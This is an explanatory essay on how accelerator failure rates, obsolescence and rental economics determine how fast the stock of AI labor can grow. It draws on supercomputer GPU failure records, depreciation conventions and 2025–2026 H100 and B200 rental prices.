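# How chip depreciation and model obsolescence limit the accumulation of AI labor

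## AI labor as a stock that has to be replaced

AI labor is the work that running AI systems do, counted as the number of human workers it could replace. A trained model is a large file of numbers that produces nothing until someone loads it onto accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs. These chips cost money and eventually fail, and manufacturers keep bringing out better ones. The amount of AI labor the world can build up therefore depends partly on how much of it drops out each year and needs replacing.

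A firm can spend part of this year's revenue on machines and have more machines next year, but nobody can increase the supply of human workers this way, since people take about twenty years to raise. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, call an input "accumulable" if reinvesting output increases it. Capital, computing power and energy all qualify, and human labor does not. AI that could substitute for workers would make labor accumulable, because output could buy chips to run copies of a model, and the copies would produce more output, some of which could buy more chips. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that this loop could lead to explosive growth, meaning growth of world output by more than 30% a year.

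The rate at which compute accumulates changes over time. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models compute as a separate kind of capital that gradually replaces labor. In the model, all new investment goes into compute at first because it earns the highest return there. As compute accumulates, its return falls to that of other capital.

*How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2025, estimates that OpenAI could run about 7 million digital workers on the tasks AI could already do, with a 90% range of 400,000 to 300 million. It divides the estimated 19 trillion tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI's GPT-5 model handled per day by the number of tokens a person gets through in a working day. It estimates the human figure both from the speed of human thought and from the number of tokens GPT-5 needs for software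 tasks of known length. OpenAI used about 480,000 "H100 equivalents" (the H100 is an Nvidia data-center GPU) to run its models, so the central estimate works out to roughly 15 workers per chip. A cruder method, which divides OpenAI's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000 workers.

This wide range matters less for depreciation than one might expect. If a tenth of the chips fail, a tenth of the AI labor is lost, whether the chips were running 100,000 workers or 7 million. The same holds for the world's compute stock, the total computing capacity installed and working. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates this stock at around 20 million H100 equivalents.

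### The accumulation law

In words: the change in the stock of AI labor over a year equals the new investment divided by the cost per AI worker, minus the depreciation rate times the existing stock. In symbols:

ΔL = I/c − δL

Here L is the number of AI workers, I is the year's spending on new ones, c is the cost of setting up one AI worker, and δ is the depreciation rate, the share of working capacity lost each year. Erdil and Besiroglu use the same law and set I equal to economic output times the share of output that people save times the share of those savings that goes into AI. Their c covers electricity as well as computing hardware.

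Suppose a country has 1 million AI workers. Each costs $10,000 to set up and produces $25,000 of output a year, of which the owners reinvest a fifth. That $5 billion of investment pays for 500,000 new AI workers. If the depreciation rate is 30%, 300,000 of the old ones are lost, so the country ends the year with 1.2 million. Three-fifths of the spending was replacement investment, which only made up for losses. The following year, $6 billion pays for 600,000 new workers while 360,000 old ones are lost, leaving 1.44 million. The stock grows by 20% a year and doubles in just under four years.

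If the depreciation rate fell to 10% and everything else stayed the same, the stock would grow by 40% a year and double in about two years. At 50%, it would not grow, because every dollar would be spent on replacements.

The example holds output per AI worker constant, which overstates how much AI labor can accumulate, because buildings, equipment and power would have to grow along with the number of workers. It also holds c constant even though computing gets cheaper, which has the opposite effect.

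### From a lifetime to a yearly rate

People usually quote the life of a chip in years, while the law needs a rate. Suppose a fleet loses a constant share δ of whatever is left. Then a fraction e^(−δt) still works after t years, the average chip lasts 1/δ years, and half the fleet has gone after about 0.69/δ years. That last figure is the half-life. The loss over the first twelve months comes out slightly below δ, because the fleet shrinks as the year goes on. (The example above took its 30% off once a year, which is close enough for round numbers.)

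| Average life | Constant rate (1 ÷ life) | Lost in first 12 months | Half-life | Double-declining rate (2 ÷ life) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 33% | 28% | 2.1 years | 67% |
| 5 years | 20% | 18% | 3.5 years | 40% |
| 6 years | 17% | 15% | 4.2 years | 33% |
| 10 years | 10% | 9.5% | 6.9 years | 20% |

The last column uses a different convention, the "double-declining balance" method described in the OECD's *Measuring Capital* (2009), a manual for national statisticians. This method sets the yearly depreciation rate at two divided by the service life. The two is based on a company that buys the same amount of equipment every year and writes it down in equal steps. On average, its equipment is half written off, so a year's write-down is twice as large a share of the remaining value as of the purchase price. But the OECD warns that no broad evidence supports the number. A six-year life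 can therefore mean a rate of 17% or 33% a year, depending on the convention.

A constant rate also implies that some chips fail early and others last well beyond the average life. The opposite assumption is that every chip works at full capacity until a fixed age and then stops. Economists call this "one-hoss shay", after a carriage in a nineteenth-century American poem that runs perfectly for a hundred years and then falls to pieces all at once. Of 1,000 chips with an average life of five years, a constant rate leaves 819 working after one year, 549 after three, 368 after five and 135 after ten. Under the one-hoss-shay pattern, all 1,000 work for five years and then stop.

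In a fleet that stays the same size, a fixed retirement age and a constant rate of loss require the same number of replacements each year. In a growing fleet, a fixed retirement age requires far fewer. Suppose a company buys 1,000 chips in its first year and doubles the order every year, so that after five years it has 31,000. When the first batch reaches retirement age, the company loses 1,000 chips, or about 3% of the fleet. A constant loss of 20% a year would remove about 6,000 from the same fleet. The larger batches retire later, but while purchases are growing this fast, each year's retirements remain a small share of the fleet.

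The OECD still recommends constant depreciation rates, because assets in a batch retire at different ages and the batch as a whole often declines by a roughly constant share each year. That seems reasonable for long-established types of equipment. But most of the world's AI chips are young and their number has been growing fast, and the choice of depreciation pattern matters most under those conditions.

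### Three lives of one chip

People use a chip's "life" in at least three senses, only one of which has been used so far. These senses give different lifespans for Nvidia's A100, a GPU launched in 2020.

A chip's physical life is the time until it fails beyond repair. In March 2026, Nvidia said that A100s it had shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization (Jain 2026, *Nvidia Says Its 6-Year Old A100 Chips Are Running At Full Tilt*). A June 2026 blog post, *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, cites a similar claim by the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, that AWS had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in chips that last, and neither claim gives a failure rate. Nvidia's claim shows that A100s can last six years, but not how many failed sooner. AWS's claim is about servers, and a company can keep a server running by replacing the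 GPUs inside it.

An A100 chip's economic life lasts as long as its rent covers its running costs and no other use of the same power and space would earn more, so it can end while the chip still works perfectly. In December 2025 an A100 rented for between $1 and $2 an hour, according to *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), a note from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

Accounting depreciation spreads a chip's cost over its useful life. IASB's *International Accounting Standard 16 Property, Plant and Equipment*, which companies in many countries follow, defines useful life as the period over which a company expects to have an asset available for use. A company that pays $12,000 for a chip and expects no resale value books $2,000 a year over six years, or $2,400 over five. The choice changes the company's reported profit but not how much the chip computes.

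Managers are supposed to account for wear and obsolescence when they estimate an asset's useful life, and to review the estimate every year, according to CPDbox's *IAS 16 PPE Explained (2025)*. But the estimate covers only the time one owner plans to use the asset. The Association of Corporate Treasurers' *Economic life* quotes the standard's caution that useful life may be shorter than economic life, since a company may intend to sell the asset while it can still work for years.

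American companies report under separate U.S. rules, which also spread the cost of equipment over its estimated life. IntuitionLabs, summarizing company filings, gives five or six years for servers and networking equipment at three hyperscalers (companies that run data centers at the largest scale): Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Amazon, also a hyperscaler, cut its estimate from six years to five for part of its fleet from January 2025. Later that year, a public dispute began over whether such estimates are too long. A company that bought an A100 in 2020 and chose five years finished writing it off in 2025, but may still be renting it out.

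### Lost value and lost work

The gap between what a machine is worth and what it can do long predates AI. Whelan (2002), in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity*, illustrates it with a lightbulb that shines at full power for exactly ten years. The bulb loses about 10% of its value each year because a buyer gets fewer years of light, but it stays at full brightness until the end. Someone who buys one bulb a year ends up with ten at full power, which by Whelan's weights are together worth about six and a half new ones. Statisticians therefore measure both a wealth stock, which adds up what the equipment is worth, and a productive stock, which adds up what it can contribute to production.

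An old lightbulb's price can fall even if nothing better comes along, but with computers something better usually does. A vintage is all the chips, or all the models, that date from the same period and share its technology. Obsolescence is the value an old vintage loses, even though it still works, because something better or cheaper has appeared. Whelan argued that obsolescence, and owners' anticipation of it, explained most of the fall in computers' prices as they aged. One of his clues was that the underlying price studies covered IBM machines guaranteed to be repaired or replaced. Wear should have cost their owners nothing, yet the machines still lost value quickly.

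AI chips show the same split between price and output. Princeton CITP found that the rent for an H100 fell about 70%, from a peak of over $8 an hour to around $2.50 by late 2025. A working H100 still did as many operations per second as before. Demand then jumped in spring 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that H100 rental prices were up 40%. Higher demand does not repair broken chips, so market price is a poor measure of how much capacity has been lost.

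Obsolescence can eventually remove real capacity as well as value. The OECD gives the example of an energy-hungry machine that stops producing because its owner scraps it when power becomes too expensive. Owners have other options before that point. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out that older GPUs can stay in use by moving to less demanding tasks.

Models also become obsolete, although their weights, the numbers that training produces, do not wear out. A company can copy the weights onto as many chips as it owns. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) treats a trained model as capital that use does not deplete but that loses value whenever a rival improves, so even a market leader has to keep investing to maintain its position. The paper uses a theoretical model and a calibrated simulation, and does not measure how fast real AI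 models lose value. A superseded model can still do everything it could before, but it loses value because the chips that ran it can run its successor instead.

Projections of AI growth often combine these losses into a single depreciation rate. *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), a simulation of how AI automation might spread through the economy, applies the accumulation law to computing capacity with a depreciation rate of about 30% a year, citing both physical degradation and obsolescence. If the rate is constant, the average life is 3.3 years. The right rate depends on the purpose. The OECD separates the investment that keeps productive capacity intact from the investment that keeps the owners' wealth intact, and a falling price for new equipment counts as a loss only in the second case.

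Estimating the growth of AI labor therefore requires separating the losses that reduce how much work AI can do from those that only reduce the value of the owner's assets. Suppose that in the country with 1 million AI workers, only 10 percentage points of the 30% were lost capacity and the other 20 were lost value. Its AI workforce would then grow by 40% a year instead of 20%.

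## How long accelerators physically last

The public failure records of two research supercomputers, Titan and Delta, are better evidence of how long accelerators physically last than Nvidia's and AWS's claims about old A100s.

### Titan

The Titan supercomputer, which had 18,688 Nvidia GPUs, began running at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in 2012. The lab retired it in August 2019, according to HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019). *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* (Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues, 2020) covers more than 100,000 years of combined GPU running time.

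Hardware problems in Titan forced three rounds of rework, two on the GPUs' mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards. One early problem was in the connectors between the GPUs and the ordinary processors, not in the chips. Oak Ridge Today reported that the connectors had too much gold on them, which made the solder crack.

Titan ran well for a while after that. As it entered its third year, program director Buddy Bland said in The Next Platform's *Lessons Learned on the World’s Largest GPU Supercomputer* that it was much more stable than the lab had expected. But GPU-related failures rose sharply in 2015, and the lab decided to replace about half the GPUs, according to *GPU age-aware scheduling to improve the reliability of leadership jobs on Titan*.

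Because of these replacements, Titan's records cover more than 30,000 GPUs. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) separates GPUs the lab installed before January 1, 2016 from those it installed later. Of the 19,319 older GPUs, 4,220 (22%) failed while in Titan, but only a few of the newer ones did.

A "failure" in these data is the first time a GPU had one of two serious errors. In 3,093 cases it was a memory error, and in the other 1,127 the GPU lost contact with its host processor. Ostrouchov and colleagues had linked both to failing resistors on the GPU's circuit board. These errors often, but not always, led to a replacement, so 22% may overstate the share of GPUs that became unusable. Many of the failures came at around three and a half years of age, which is why there was so little sign of them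 in the first two years.

Heat made a large difference to how long Titan's GPUs lasted. Each cabinet held three stacked cages of GPUs, with the coolest air at the bottom. Min and colleagues found that GPUs in the bottom cage lasted longest and those in the top cage failed soonest. GPUs in the row of cabinets near a wall also had shorter lives than those next to open space, possibly because heat escaped less easily there. *SSH-Net* (2026), which applies a neural network to the same records, also estimates that the risk of failure was highest in the top cage.

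According to *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, the original study's survival curves show that over 95% of the GPUs in the bottom cage survived three years. After six years, survival in that cage ranged from over 90% in the best positions to just over 60% in the worst.

At a constant rate, 95% survival after three years means a loss of 1.7% a year, and 60% survival after six years means 8.5%. The whole machine had 4,220 failures in a little over 100,000 GPU-years, or about 4% a year. The older GPUs had nearly all of the failures but only part of the running time, so their rate must have been higher. The newer GPUs, which numbered a little over 10,000, ran for at most three and a half years each. That leaves at least 60,000 or so GPU-years for the older ones, so their rate was between 4% and 7% a year.

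Titan's older GPUs had a faulty part, and most of their replacements did not fail. I don't expect every fleet to have such a fault, but a new design can easily have one that takes three years to appear.

### Delta

Delta, at the University of Illinois, uses much newer chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers its 1,168 GPUs: 400 A40s, 448 A100s and 320 H100s. The A40s and A100s logged 63,253 errors over 855 days. More than half were memory errors of a single type, and one defective GPU produced 99% of those.

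Most errors cause downtime but don't destroy the chip. A node (one server with several GPUs) ran for an average of 67 hours between errors and then took about 0.3 hours to recover, so it was available 99.5% of the time and down for about seven minutes a day. This calculation assumes that every error stops the node, although a third of the jobs that encountered an error in the links between GPUs finished normally.

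Seven minutes of downtime a day matters more for large jobs, because a training run that needs every GPU at once has to stop when any of them does. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long job on 800 GPUs with a 1% hourly chance of a GPU failure. The job needed 20% more GPUs as spares (160) when recovery took 40 minutes, but only 5% more when it took five minutes.

Keeping spare chips raises the cost of AI labor without adding to depreciation. A company that holds 5% extra chips in reserve pays about 5% more for each AI worker it sets up, which raises c in the accumulation law but does not change δ. If the company instead loses 5% of its chips every year and doesn't replace them, about a quarter are gone after six years.

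A later study, *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025), reports how many chips Delta's staff physically replaced. Over 895 days, they replaced four of the 448 A100s, all because the chips would not start up. Over 146 days, they replaced two of the 608 H100s because of memory faults. That is about 0.4% a year for the A100s and 0.8% for the H100s. The A100s logged 14,821 serious errors over the same 895 days, or about 3,700 for every chip replaced.

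Two replacements are too few to estimate the replacement rate precisely. A true rate anywhere from 0.1% to 3% a year could plausibly have produced the H100 result.

Each H100 had uncorrectable memory errors about three times as often as an A100, probably largely because it had 96 GB of memory instead of 40 GB. Both chips can swap a faulty row of memory for a spare one, but the H100 has no more spare rows than the A100. The swap failed eight times on the H100s and never on the A100s. In other respects the H100s were more reliable. A small control processor caused 3,857 errors on the A100s and three on the H100s, an improvement that Cui and colleagues credit partly to better driver software.

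Delta's chips ran under milder conditions than some commercial chips may face. Liquid cooling kept them at around 40°C on average and always below 50°C, and they were busy only about half the time. The counts also exclude the testing period, when errors were about ten times as frequent and engineers replaced faulty hardware. Finally, 895 days is about two and a half years, a year less than the age at which many of Titan's GPUs failed.

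Results from a single machine can also reflect its settings and workloads. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025) addresses this by comparing 10,693 GPUs of the A100's generation across Delta and two other supercomputers, but it covers memory errors rather than chips that died.

### The 9% and three-year claims

The Tom's Hardware article *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* gives two much more pessimistic figures: a 9% annual failure rate for H100s and a lifespan of one to three years for data-center GPUs in general.

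The 9% is based on Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, a large language model, on 16,384 H100s. TrendForce reports that the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and that Meta attributed 148 of them to GPU failures, including failures of the links between GPUs, and 72 to the GPUs' memory. Those 220 interruptions equal 1.3% of the number of GPUs in 54 days, or 9% in a year at the same rate. (Counting all 419 would give 17%.) The article multiplied the 9% by three to get 27% over three years.

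A GPU failure stops the run even if restarting the GPU fixes the problem, so the interruption counts do not show how many of the 220 failures were permanent.

Delta's H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors in 146 days, an annual rate equal to about 10% of the chips and close to Meta's figure. But staff replaced only two chips, or 0.8% a year. Meta's share of dead chips may have been higher, since its count included other kinds of GPU failure. Even so, Meta's 9% looks more like an upper limit on the share of young H100s that die each year than an estimate of it.

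Scaling up from 54 days also assumes a constant failure rate. Tom's Hardware expected the rate to rise after a year of heavy use. At Delta, errors became much rarer after the testing period and then showed no clear trend.

The three-year claim has a weaker basis. *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* traces it to a social media post by Tech Fund, an anonymous technology investor. The post quoted an unnamed AI architect at Google, who said that under constant heavy use "the lifespan will be three years at most." The quote includes no failure counts. It seems to come from an interview arranged by Tegus, a company that pays industry insiders hundreds of dollars an hour to answer questions. If so, the architect had a reason to sound confident.

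Operators report longer lifetimes. According to the same post, Google has said that it has eight-year-old TPUs running at "100% utilization", a stronger claim than Nvidia and AWS have made about A100s. All three companies have money at stake, because Nvidia sells chips, while Google and AWS rent them out and spread their cost over several years. Still, if Google's statement is accurate, at least some accelerators last well beyond three years.

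Failure records are stronger evidence that GPUs usually last more than three years. Delta's staff replaced four A100s in 895 days. They would have replaced about 370 if the A100s lasted three years on average and failed at a constant rate, or about 100 if 9% failed each year. Delta's A100s hadn't reached three years, so their records can't rule out a sudden wave of failures at that age, but over 95% of the GPUs in Titan's bottom cage lasted longer than that.

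### A range for yearly physical loss

The table converts each figure to a constant yearly rate and shows how much of a fleet would still work after six years.

| Fleet or claim | What the figure counts | Yearly rate | Still working after 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100s | Chips replaced | 0.4% | 98% |
| Delta, H100s | Chips replaced | 0.8% | 95% |
| Titan, bottom cage, first 3 years | First serious error | 1.7% | 90% |
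| Titan, all GPUs | First serious error | 4% | 78% |
| Meta, H100s | Interruptions due to GPUs or their memory | 9% | 58% |
| Three-year average life | No failure data | 33% | 14% |

A reasonable estimate is that 1% to 5% of chips fail permanently each year during the first six years. The low end is slightly above Delta's rates, to allow for heavier use and for chips that fail during testing. The high end is slightly above the average for Titan, which had a known defect and uneven cooling. A fleet with a bad batch of chips or poor cooling could lose more, and 9% a year is a reasonable pessimistic estimate.

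A physical failure rate of 5% would be only a sixth of the 30% depreciation rate in Epoch AI's *GATE* model, so obsolescence would have to account for the rest.

The estimate is least certain for the newest chips. The H100 evidence covers five months at Delta and 54 days at Meta, and neither fleet included Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. A Blackwell B100 reportedly draws about twice as much power as an A100, and Titan's record shows how much heat can affect a chip's lifespan. Liquid cooling may offset some of the extra heat. It kept Delta's chips cool, but those chips draw less power than Blackwell.

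These records also don't show how quickly current chips wear out after year six. The A100 only launched in 2020, and Titan's record stops just before seven years because the lab moved on to newer hardware. Failures could rise steeply at that age. For now, such a rise would have little effect on the world's compute stock, since most AI chips are much younger, but it would matter more once purchases stopped growing and the average chip got older.

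## When a working chip stops being worth running

Perhaps 1% to 5% of a fleet's chips fail each year, so most chips will still work when their owner switches them off. An owner can have reason to do that much sooner at a site with no room for new chips than at one with spare power.

### The retirement rule

Suppose a data center has unused power and space. An old chip there doesn't take the place of anything else, so the owner should run it for as long as

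p > v

where p is the hourly rent and v is the hourly running cost: electricity, cooling, maintenance and whatever else the owner would save by switching the chip off. The purchase price doesn't matter, because switching the chip off won't bring that money back.

Most chips pass this test easily. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that a new rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs costs about $200,000 a year to run, or 32 cents per GPU per hour. An A100 draws less power and rented for $1 to $2 an hour in late 2025, at least three times that running cost. In *The Second Contract*, the investor newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) argues that a rack with power and cooling has almost no other use, so its owner will accept any price above the running cost.

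An owner who could sell the chip should also count the resale value it loses while it stays in use. But many owners can't sell. The newsletter Cape Fear reports that loan agreements bar three GPU cloud companies, CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, from selling GPU servers in the ordinary course of business. Accelerators sold separately do trade second-hand, but none of the companies in the newsletter's comparison uses those prices to value its equipment. Rents are therefore better public evidence of what old chips are worth than resale prices are.

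The test is harder to pass at a site with no spare power, where a new chip can only go in if an old one comes out. The old chip then has to earn more per kilowatt than its replacement would earn after paying for itself:

(p_old − v_old) / w_old > (p_new − v_new − k) / w_new

w is the power each chip draws, including its share of the server's power, and k is the new chip's purchase price spread over the hours it will run, plus a return for investors. The left side has no k because the owner has already paid for the old chip. Where floor space is the limit instead of power, w stands for space. The old chip must also pass the first test.

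A chip can therefore be profitable and still be worth removing.

### A site with 10 megawatts

Nvidia's data sheets list a maximum power of 10.2 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s and 14.3 kilowatts for one with eight B200s, which are from the Blackwell generation. A site with 10 megawatts for its servers can therefore power about 7,840 H100s or 5,590 B200s. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and a B200 about 2,250 trillion. If H100s already use all of the site's power, scrapping them while they still work and installing the smaller number of B200s would increase the site's computing capacity by 62%.

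Whether it would pay depends on prices. The equipment itself accounts for about two-thirds of the 72-GPU rack's $4.5 million cost, or roughly $42,000 per GPU. This price is approximate for the B200 because the rack uses a closely related chip. Recovering that cost over five years with a 15% annual return takes $1.42 an hour per GPU. SemiAnalysis reports that long rental contracts usually lock in returns in the teens. For simplicity, we assume both chips cost 32 cents an hour to run and are always rented out.

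On November 28, 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour and a B200 for $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). After running costs, the H100 earns $2.63 an hour, or $2.06 per kilowatt. The B200 earns $7.78 an hour, or $4.35 per kilowatt, after both running costs and the hourly share of its purchase price. The owner would therefore earn more from the same power by replacing the H100s, even though each one rents for nine times what it costs to run.

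The B200's advantage over the H100 depends on the rents used. On September 7, Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, had the H100 at $3.28 and the B200 at $6.75, as 정 reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). At those prices, the B200's advantage is only about a fifth.

Contract length makes an even bigger difference. In October 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure brings in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that only contracts of three to six months pay that much. Recent three-year contracts pay a little over $20 million per megawatt a year, and five-year contracts pay between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. If those megawatts refer to power at the servers, a five-year contract would bring in only $2.00 to $3.80 an hour for each B200.

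| Rents used | H100, per kilowatt-hour | B200 after paying for itself, per kilowatt-hour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 28, 2026 | $2.06 | $4.35 | Replace |
| September 7, 2026 | $2.32 | $2.80 | Replace, narrowly |
| H100 at $2.95, B200 on a five-year contract | $2.06 | $0.13 to $1.16 | Keep |

The last row is slightly biased against the B200, because the H100's short-term rent may not last five years either. But an owner who keeps the H100 can still replace it when its rent falls, perhaps with a better chip than the B200. Based on the five-year prices, replacement becomes worthwhile when the H100's rent drops to between $0.50 and $1.80 an hour.

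The example also depends on how much more efficient the new chip is. *GPU Useful Life*, an unsigned research note, estimates that each generation delivers three to four times the performance per watt of the last, or 9 to 16 times over two generations. The data sheets show a gain of only 1.6 times from the H100 to the B200 when both use 16-bit numbers. The gain is about 3.2 times when the B200 uses 4-bit numbers and the H100 uses 8-bit ones, the smallest floating-point format it supports. The note's estimate is therefore plausible for running models that still work well at low precision, but not for all AI computing.

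### When new chips are scarce

The comparison above assumes that the owner can get B200s, which was difficult for much of 2026. SemiAnalysis reported in the spring that new Blackwell deployments would have to wait until June or July, and that customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

If no replacement is available, removing an H100 leaves an empty slot that earns nothing. The right-hand side of the second formula is then zero, so the H100 is worth running as long as it earns enough to cover its running cost.

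Higher prices for new chips do much less to keep old ones in use than a lack of new chips does. At the November rents, the price of a B200 would have to rise from $42,000 to about $160,000 before keeping the H100 made more sense. This again assumes that the B200's rent stays high for five years, which would be a risky assumption for a buyer paying $160,000.

A company that can get a few B200s can keep its H100s running if it has empty slots for the new chips at another site. It has to remove old chips only when every site it could use is full.

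A glut of new chips can also keep old ones in use by lowering the rent a replacement would earn. Tunguz (2026), an investor who tracks rental prices, found that in November 2025 a B200 rented for only 28 cents an hour more than an H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The difference wouldn't have covered the $1.42 an hour needed to pay for the B200, even before counting its extra power use, so replacing an H200 would have lost money unless the purchase price of a B200 had also fallen sharply.

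### What A100s and H100s have rented for

In November 2020, Amazon began renting out servers with eight A100s for $32.77 an hour, or $4.10 per chip. Five years later, A100s rented for a quarter to half of that per-chip price.

H100 rents started higher and fell faster. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon often listed servers with eight H100s at more than $60 an hour in mid-2023, or over $7.50 per chip. By late 2025 the rent had fallen by more than half. *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse* (Crosley, 2025) links the drop to the entry of more than 300 providers. Crosley dates the $8 peak to late 2024, but an index from the data company Silicon Data was already at $3.06 that September. The $8 is probably the price advertised by the most expensive clouds.

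Advertised rental prices often differ from what customers pay. In mid-October 2026, one index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Prices from two dates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same measure.

| Measure of H100 rent | Start | End | Change |
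|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data index | $3.06 (September 2024) | $2.36 (June 2025) | −23% |
| SemiAnalysis, one-year contracts | $1.70 (October 2025) | $2.35 (March 2026) | +38% |
| Ornn, hourly cloud rent | $2.69 (early August 2026) | $3.28 (September 7, 2026) | +22% |
| Nebius, list price | $3.85 (September 2026) | $4.50 (October 2026) | +17% |

H100 rents fell faster in 2025. According to IntuitionLabs, Amazon cut its H100 rental price by about 44% in June, and smaller clouds were charging $1.49 to $2.99 an hour by late in the year. SemiAnalysis writes that most people in the industry expected rents to keep falling because Blackwell chips could do the same computing for much less.

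The drop in Silicon Data's index works out to about 29% a year. If it had continued without interruption, H100 rents would not have reached the 32-cent running cost until early 2031, more than eight years after the chip's launch. At a site with spare power, an H100 could have lost almost 90% of its mid-2025 rent and still been worth running.

Instead, rents rose. SemiAnalysis attributes this mostly to demand, as companies were running many AI agents at once, especially for programming, and more people were using openly available models and generating images and video. Supply also tightened. Memory chip prices rose so fast in early 2026 that server makers raised their prices by even more, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new data centers as a result. AI labs also renewed the contracts on their existing H100s, so those chips did not return to the market.

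SemiAnalysis helps to arrange rental deals and sells data to the companies involved, so it has a stake in the market. But Ornn's prices also rose, and 정 similarly attributes the rise to companies turning to H100s because they couldn't get enough of Nvidia's newest chips. The cloud company Nebius then raised its list prices in October 2026, according to 钛媒体's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*.

Prices rose more for the newest chips than for the H100. Nebius raised its price by 17% for the H100 and by 21% for the B300, a later Blackwell chip. Silicon Data's figures, in 钛媒体's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, show short-term B200 rents rising by 28% between May and November 2026, much more than H100 and A100 rents. Tunguz treats the widening price gap between generations as a sign that older chips are depreciating. That seems right, even though H100 owners were earning more dollars per hour than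 a year before, because at a full site an old chip's rent matters only relative to a new one's.

### Moving old chips to other work

An old chip can keep earning money by doing a different job. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) divides a GPU's life into three stages: training the largest models in years one and two, answering users in real time in years three and four, and then work that can wait, such as processing documents overnight. It argues from this pattern that GPUs stay useful for much longer than two or three years, and expects large cloud companies to settle on five. The stages are a framework rather than a record of what individual chips did, and many of the companies SiliconANGLE covers also sponsor it.

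The order isn't fixed, either. SemiAnalysis reports that some training still gets the best value from H100s, while serving the largest models to users often works best on the newest racks. These models are usually "mixtures of experts", which spread their weights over many chips and use only some of the weights for each token. According to 정, H100s now do real-time work, train small and medium-sized models, and adapt existing models to new tasks.

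Memory is one limit on what an old chip can do. Llama 3 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Holding them takes three B200s with 180 gigabytes each, or six H100s with 80 gigabytes each. A server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s can't hold them. The chips also need memory for the conversations they are processing, so the number needed in practice is higher.

Splitting a model across more chips also makes the network more important, because the chips have to exchange results for every token. The fast links in a standard H100 server connect eight GPUs, while Nvidia's largest Blackwell racks connect 72. Once a model needs more than eight H100s, some of the traffic has to use slower links between servers.

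Newer chips gain speed partly by calculating in smaller number formats that older chips' hardware doesn't support. The A100 has no hardware for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, which the H100 introduced, and the H100 has none for the 4-bit arithmetic that came with Blackwell. An older chip can still store weights in a smaller format and convert them before calculating, which saves memory but doesn't speed up the calculations.

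Software support also eventually ends. In August 2025 Nvidia released version 13 of CUDA, its programming platform for GPUs, without support for the V100, a data-center chip from 2017. Owners can keep using older versions of CUDA, but new models and tools increasingly won't run on those versions. Eight years of support is longer than most estimates of a chip's economic life, so a chip usually stops being worth running for other reasons first.

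These limits lower the rent an old chip can earn, but rarely to zero. According to Cape Fear, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle still list prices for accelerators from 2014 and 2016. A listing doesn't prove that customers rent these chips, but the companies would have little reason to keep offering them if nobody did.

### The case for short lives and the case for long ones

In March 2025, while promoting Blackwell, Huang said that once it was shipping in volume, you couldn't give away Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100 and H200. His forecast was badly wrong, since an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour eighteen months later. By September 2026, with customers worried about how long their chips would hold their value, Huang was describing Nvidia's hardware as durable and in high demand for rental, 정 reports.

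But the remark had a real argument behind it. Suppose Blackwell chips became so plentiful that a B200's rent fell to $1.74 an hour, just enough to cover its running and purchase costs. An H100 does 44% as many 16-bit operations, so it should rent for about 76 cents, still more than twice its running cost. For work that can use 4-bit numbers on the B200, the H100 does only 22% as many operations and would rent for about 38 cents, barely more than its running cost.

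If each later generation halved the cost of computing, the H100's rent would fall from 76 cents to 38 cents after one more generation and 19 cents after two. At 19 cents, it would lose money even at a site with spare power. *GPU Useful Life* assumes a new generation every two years, with the second one after Blackwell due in 2028, so the H100 would have an economic life of six years or slightly more. SiliconANGLE expects new designs every 12 to 18 months, which would shorten that life.

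Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in late 2025 that the company had begun to spread out its purchases so that its chips wouldn't all become obsolete at once, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025).

The best evidence that chips have long useful lives is what customers have agreed to pay for old ones. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 at the same rates they had signed two or three years earlier, and that some renewals run until 2028. By then the oldest H100s will be about six years old. Goedecke adds in the June 2026 blog post on GPU lifespans that the even older A100s were still easy to rent.

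These renewals are anecdotes from a single firm, and customers agreed to them during a shortage. They show that an H100 can keep its full rent for three years when new chips are hard to get, which is more than most analysts expected. We can't infer from them what an H100 would earn if anyone could buy a B200.

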